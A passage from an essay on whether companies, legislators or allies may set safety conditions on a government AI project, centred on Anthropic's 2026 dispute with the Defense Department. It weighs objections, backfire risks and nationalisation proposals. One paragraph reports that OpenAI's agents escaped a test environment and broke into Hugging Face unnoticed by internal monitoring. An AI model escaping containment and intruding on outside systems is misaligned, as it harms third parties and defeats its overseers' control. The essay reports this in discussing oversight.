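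A statute with its own enforcer ranks low for stopping the project, but the higher-ranked methods depend on what an enforcer can find out. Legislators would do best to combine them by having inspectors in the legislative branch report before each funding vote. Officials who shut the inspectors out would then get no money for the next run. If companies were paying, legislators would have to use their control over the salaries and legal powers of the officials in charge instead, and a president willing to break the law could still keep the project going for a while, as the National Security Council's staff did with the contras.

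## Who may set conditions, and when demands backfire

If Congress passes a law putting inspectors in a state AI project, few people will question its right to do so. A company that demands inspectors in exchange for its model weights has no such mandate. Many officials and commentators think that private firms and their staff should not set terms for an elected government, even when the terms are good. A demand can also leave everyone less safe if the government responds by finding a less careful partner or taking what it wants.

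### The case against private conditions

The objection runs as follows:

1. Decisions about national defence belong to officials who answer to voters.
2. A private condition on a technology that the government can't do without works as a veto over those decisions.
3. Private firms and their staff who set such conditions therefore usurp public authority.

Officials made this case repeatedly during Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In February 2026, Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that Congress writes bills, the president signs them and agencies write the regulations. He said it was "not democratic" for a company to add policies of its own (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use*, 2026). In his announcement of Anthropic's exclusion, which the U.S. District Court for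 the Northern District of California reproduced in its August order, Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He said that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would decide the future of the armed forces.

An opinion article in The Washington Times (2026) pointed out that private industry had supplied radar, jet engines and GPS without getting a veto over their use. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argued in a brief supporting the government that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage (summarised in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

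Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, thinks that even mild conditions transfer power, because somebody has to interpret them. In a post quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, he asks what counts as autonomous, what counts as defensive, and whether defending an asset during an offensive operation qualifies. If the supplier has a say in the answers, it is making military policy. Luckey sells weapons to the department, so he has a commercial interest in seeming easier to work with, but the problem he describes is real.

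Gantt (2026), a law student who agrees with both of Anthropic's limits, makes the most careful version of the objection in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*. He accepts that a company may legally set terms for its services, but objects to "reverse regulation" of the government by its suppliers. Voters can't remove a company's leaders, a new chief executive could drop the terms, and the company probably can't see whether a classified customer is following them. He is most worried that private limits will take away the pressure for public ones, because a contract can quietly limit surveillance without a hearing or a vote. In the 1970s, the Senate's Church Committee exposed domestic surveillance by the CIA and FBI, the public was outraged, and Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 1978.

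### How well the premises hold

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. The disagreement is over how much follows from that. The executive is only one part of the government, and Michael's own account of democratic rule-making begins with Congress. A department that insists on every lawful use is claiming the right to do anything Congress hasn't yet forbidden. Amodei's example was that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements without a warrant, and that AI could combine such records into a picture of anyone's life. Congress has never voted either to allow or to forbid surveillance of that kind.

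Public opinion doesn't clearly favour the department either. *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?* (Wiblin, 2026) cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support companies restricting military use of their AI as to say the military should use it however it wants. But a poll doesn't give Anthropic a mandate, and the people who answered it can't hold the company to its terms. The premise about accountable officials is sound as long as those officials include legislators and judges.

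The veto premise is weaker, because the department could buy elsewhere and so was not subject to a veto. Judge Rita Lin made a similar point when she first ruled for Anthropic in March, writing that if the department was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (Fortune, 2026). Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* adds that the department had agreed to the original terms and later wanted to change them.

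Suppliers also routinely restrict military customers. In Hyperdimensional's *Clawed*, former Trump administration official Dean Ball gives the examples of a telecommunications system that the military may not use in certain countries and a fighter jet certified only for certain conditions. But Ball distinguishes between saying that a jet isn't certified above some altitude and saying that the air force may not fly it there. He thinks Anthropic's limits felt more like the second, and that companies probably shouldn't set such terms. The distinction is hard to apply, though, because Anthropic attached a policy to a technical judgment, its doubts about Claude's reliability in autonomous weapons.

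In a court declaration, Michael described a proposal that would have come much closer to a veto. He said that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. A commander who had to call the company before acting would lose some control of the operation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage policies. Wiblin says that the contract didn't let Anthropic cut the military off suddenly, and that the department later accepted the same termination terms from OpenAI.

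The veto premise would be far stronger against a developer that a state project could not replace. Such a developer also has the most leverage, so the objection is most serious when bargaining is most likely to work. Wiblin replies that democracy lets the public choose its leaders, and lets those leaders decide on national defence, but doesn't oblige anyone to supply labour or products on whatever terms the government names. That seems right for researchers, since the alternative is forced labour. It is less persuasive for a company that owns the only model of its kind, because governments have long required some monopolies to serve customers they would rather refuse.

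Even if a condition works as a veto, whether it usurps public authority depends on who holds the power afterwards. A developer that keeps the right to approve every training run has gained control over a public programme. If it instead asks for inspectors from the legislative branch to see every test result, it gains no control, and elected legislators learn things that officials might have preferred to keep from them. Most of Gantt's complaints are then much weaker, because voters can replace the legislators and the inspectors can see whether officials are complying. Congress could also use the inspection reports in hearings and in writing new laws.

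Some of the objection remains, because the developer has still chosen which kind of oversight the public gets, and it may choose one that suits it. The developer can largely answer this by asking for a statute, which Congress can amend or reject. Anthropic took a similar position in June 2026, when, according to Gantt, the government forced it to disable its newest models. The company said such limits belonged in a transparent statutory process.

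The harder a safety condition is to repeal, the longer it may last, but the more it restricts governments that voters elect later. Duties to report and admit inspectors seem easier to defend in this respect than a permanent ban on some kind of training, because they leave decisions about training to whoever holds office.

### Does the objection apply to legislators and allies?

Michael's version doesn't apply to legislators, since he names Congress as one of the bodies that should make new policy. A February article in Tech Policy Press likewise argued that limits on military AI should come from debate in Congress and not from whichever side has more contractual leverage. A senator who withholds a vote until a bill includes inspections is using a constitutional power. One can still object when a few pivotal members obtain something that most of Congress dislikes. One can also object when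 they apply pressure in private, as Senator Vandenberg did over Britain's uranium, because voters can't judge a condition they don't know about.

It is less clear whether allied governments may set conditions. American voters cannot remove a Dutch or Taiwanese minister, so the premise about accountability counts against allied governments even more than against an American company. But those ministers answer to their own voters, and an accident in an American project could harm those voters too. The United States puts conditions on its own exports, including the uranium it sold to India for Tarapur, and can hardly deny other countries the same right. An ally that ships chips only to projects with outside inspectors is setting terms for its own goods. A lasting veto over American training runs would go much further and would need open American consent through a treaty or a statute, which Britain's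 secret wartime veto lacked.

### How a demand can backfire

A legitimate demand may still be unwise, for example if it leads the government to turn to a less careful supplier. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Hegseth announced the arrival of xAI's model Grok on the department's unclassified AI network days after Grok drew worldwide criticism for generating sexualised images of people without their consent. OpenAI said in early February that it would join the network too.

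Both announcements came before Anthropic's final refusal on 26 February, so that refusal can't have caused them. They suggest that the department would have used less cautious models anyway. OpenAI's later deal for classified work is better evidence of substitution. But OpenAI kept some practical controls, so it isn't obvious that the department ended up with a less careful supplier overall. The department did lose a supplier willing to tell it that a model was unfit for a task.

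Refusing the government may also bring coercion sooner. Futurism reported that Alex Karp, who runs the military contractor Palantir, warned the industry in March 2026 that taking white-collar jobs while rejecting the military would lead to nationalisation. Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, argues that if AI becomes as powerful as nuclear weapons, a company that insists on conditions is building a rival to the state. In his view, the government will then make the company submit, destroy it, or remove its chief executive.

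Wiblin answers that a government with this fear would deal with the whole industry, propose laws and protect the technology from theft. It would not single out one company over a contract while giving its competitors looser terms. He also notes that Thompson moves from predicting what powerful states do to telling people to accept it. Wiblin is right about this, but the prediction matters more than the advice to a company deciding whether to make a demand. So far, the record supports only a moderate version of the prediction. The government punished Anthropic quickly and severely, but it did not take the company over. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said it might be better for the government to build artificial general intelligence, but he called that outcome unlikely on the current trajectory.

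Courts may also give less protection when the country is at war. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend Anthropic's designation while the case continued. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the judges, who weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against courts managing the department's AI supply during a military conflict. A project started during a national emergency would probably get similar deference.

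The project may also lose its most cautious staff. Suppose ten people in a project would report a dangerous fault if they saw it, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of seeing it. The chance that at least one sees it is 89 per cent. If eight resign because officials have rejected their demand, the chance falls to 36 per cent. Careful replacements would make up some of the loss, but a project known for driving out careful people will struggle to recruit them. Researchers can limit this danger by refusing to join, or by making demands but staying if they are rejected, though such demands are weaker threats.

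### When a demand is worth making

Suppose a demand that succeeds is worth 10 and one that fails costs 5, both compared with saying nothing. If p is the chance of success, the demand is worth making when

10p > 5(1 − p),

which means when p is greater than one third. At a 40 per cent chance, the expected gain is 4 and the expected loss is 3. At 25 per cent, the gain is only 2.5 and the loss is 3.75. In general, the chance of success has to exceed the cost of failure divided by the sum of that cost and the value of success.

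| Situation | Success is worth | Failure costs | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials merely say no | 10 | 1 | 9% |
| Basic case | 10 | 5 | 33% |
| The condition has an even chance of surviving | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Failure brings an early takeover | 10 | 20 | 67% |

Nobody can measure these quantities well. The best evidence for the chance of success is how easily the government could replace the holder and how much the condition would interfere with what officials want. Both factors favoured the Los Alamos recruits in 1943, and neither favoured Anthropic. There is no useful base rate, because histories record the dramatic bargains and leave out most requests that officials quietly turned down.

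The value of winning a safety condition depends on what it would catch and how long it would last. An incident in July 2026 suggests that outside scrutiny can catch a good deal. OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's own monitoring missed it, and Hugging Face contacted OpenAI before OpenAI knew it was responsible, according to One Thousand Means, a newsletter on AI governance from the left. OpenAI's internal checks were plainly not enough, though an outside inspector might have missed the incident too.

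The harm from failure is the hardest to estimate, partly because it falls on different people. Anthropic lost business, but the September ruling, if it stands, also makes refusal riskier for every other developer. Anthropic had warned in a statement that its designation would set "a dangerous precedent for any American company that negotiates with the government". Wiblin, speaking the day before Lin's first injunction, hoped for the opposite and thought Anthropic might win a precedent that protected the whole industry. After two rulings under different statutes, Anthropic has some of the precedent it feared and some of the protection Wiblin hoped for.

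A company may therefore weigh a demand differently than the public would. It may stay silent to protect its revenue even when a demand would be worth the risk for the public, or press a demand that wins it admirers but leaves other developers in a worse legal position. Asking for an independent inspector, and offering in advance to help with an orderly handover if the government refuses, would probably reduce the harm from a failed demand, though Anthropic's repeated offers to help with a transition didn't spare it that harm.

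### Those who would not bargain

Some people reject this calculation because they don't want the government to have control on any terms. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes both outright ownership, which he calls "hard" nationalisation, and the "soft" kind, which includes equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships. He thinks an economy discovers which ideas work through competition, and that government co-ownership would require officials to decide which companies deserve support and which technical approaches to develop. In his view, broad taxes or generally applicable regulations could address the concerns about AI without either kind of nationalisation.

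Mike Masnick is similarly hostile to equity stakes. In Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), he describes the company's proposal to give the government a 5 per cent stake in OpenAI, worth about $42.6 billion at the time, as a cut that Trump demanded for leaving AI companies alone. Someone who shares these views would focus on stopping a takeover, and might fear that negotiating safety terms would make it look respectable. That position is reasonable while a takeover can still be avoided, but it offers little protection if one goes ahead.

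Advocates of public ownership start from the opposite position but also leave the companies no say. One Thousand Means blames competition between companies for the development of dangerous systems. It proposes putting officials inside the laboratories with the power to stop dangerous work and, if necessary, allowing only a publicly owned laboratory to do frontier research. The essay argues that a credible agreement with China to slow down also requires some form of nationalisation. It criticises Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for the public to take half the equity in the big AI companies, because a government that funded social programmes from AI profits would find it harder to pause the industry.

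The essay answers the objection that this would hand AI to Trump by saying that he already controls it. That overstates his power, since Lin's injunction still binds his administration. The essay also claims that a large majority of Americans support nationalisation, citing a poll in which 69 per cent favoured taking half the companies' stock for the public. But people who want a share of the profits may not want officials to run the laboratories.

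The project would still need limits if the companies were removed from the negotiation. The essay's author accepts that a democratically governed AI could still be misaligned for technical reasons, and wants a carefully written charter for the public laboratory. Legislators would have to get the charter agreed to by a president who, since *Trump v. Slaughter*, can dismiss the people who run such bodies. The author suggests that the plan might need an enlarged Supreme Court, and gives the left until 2028 to work out the details.
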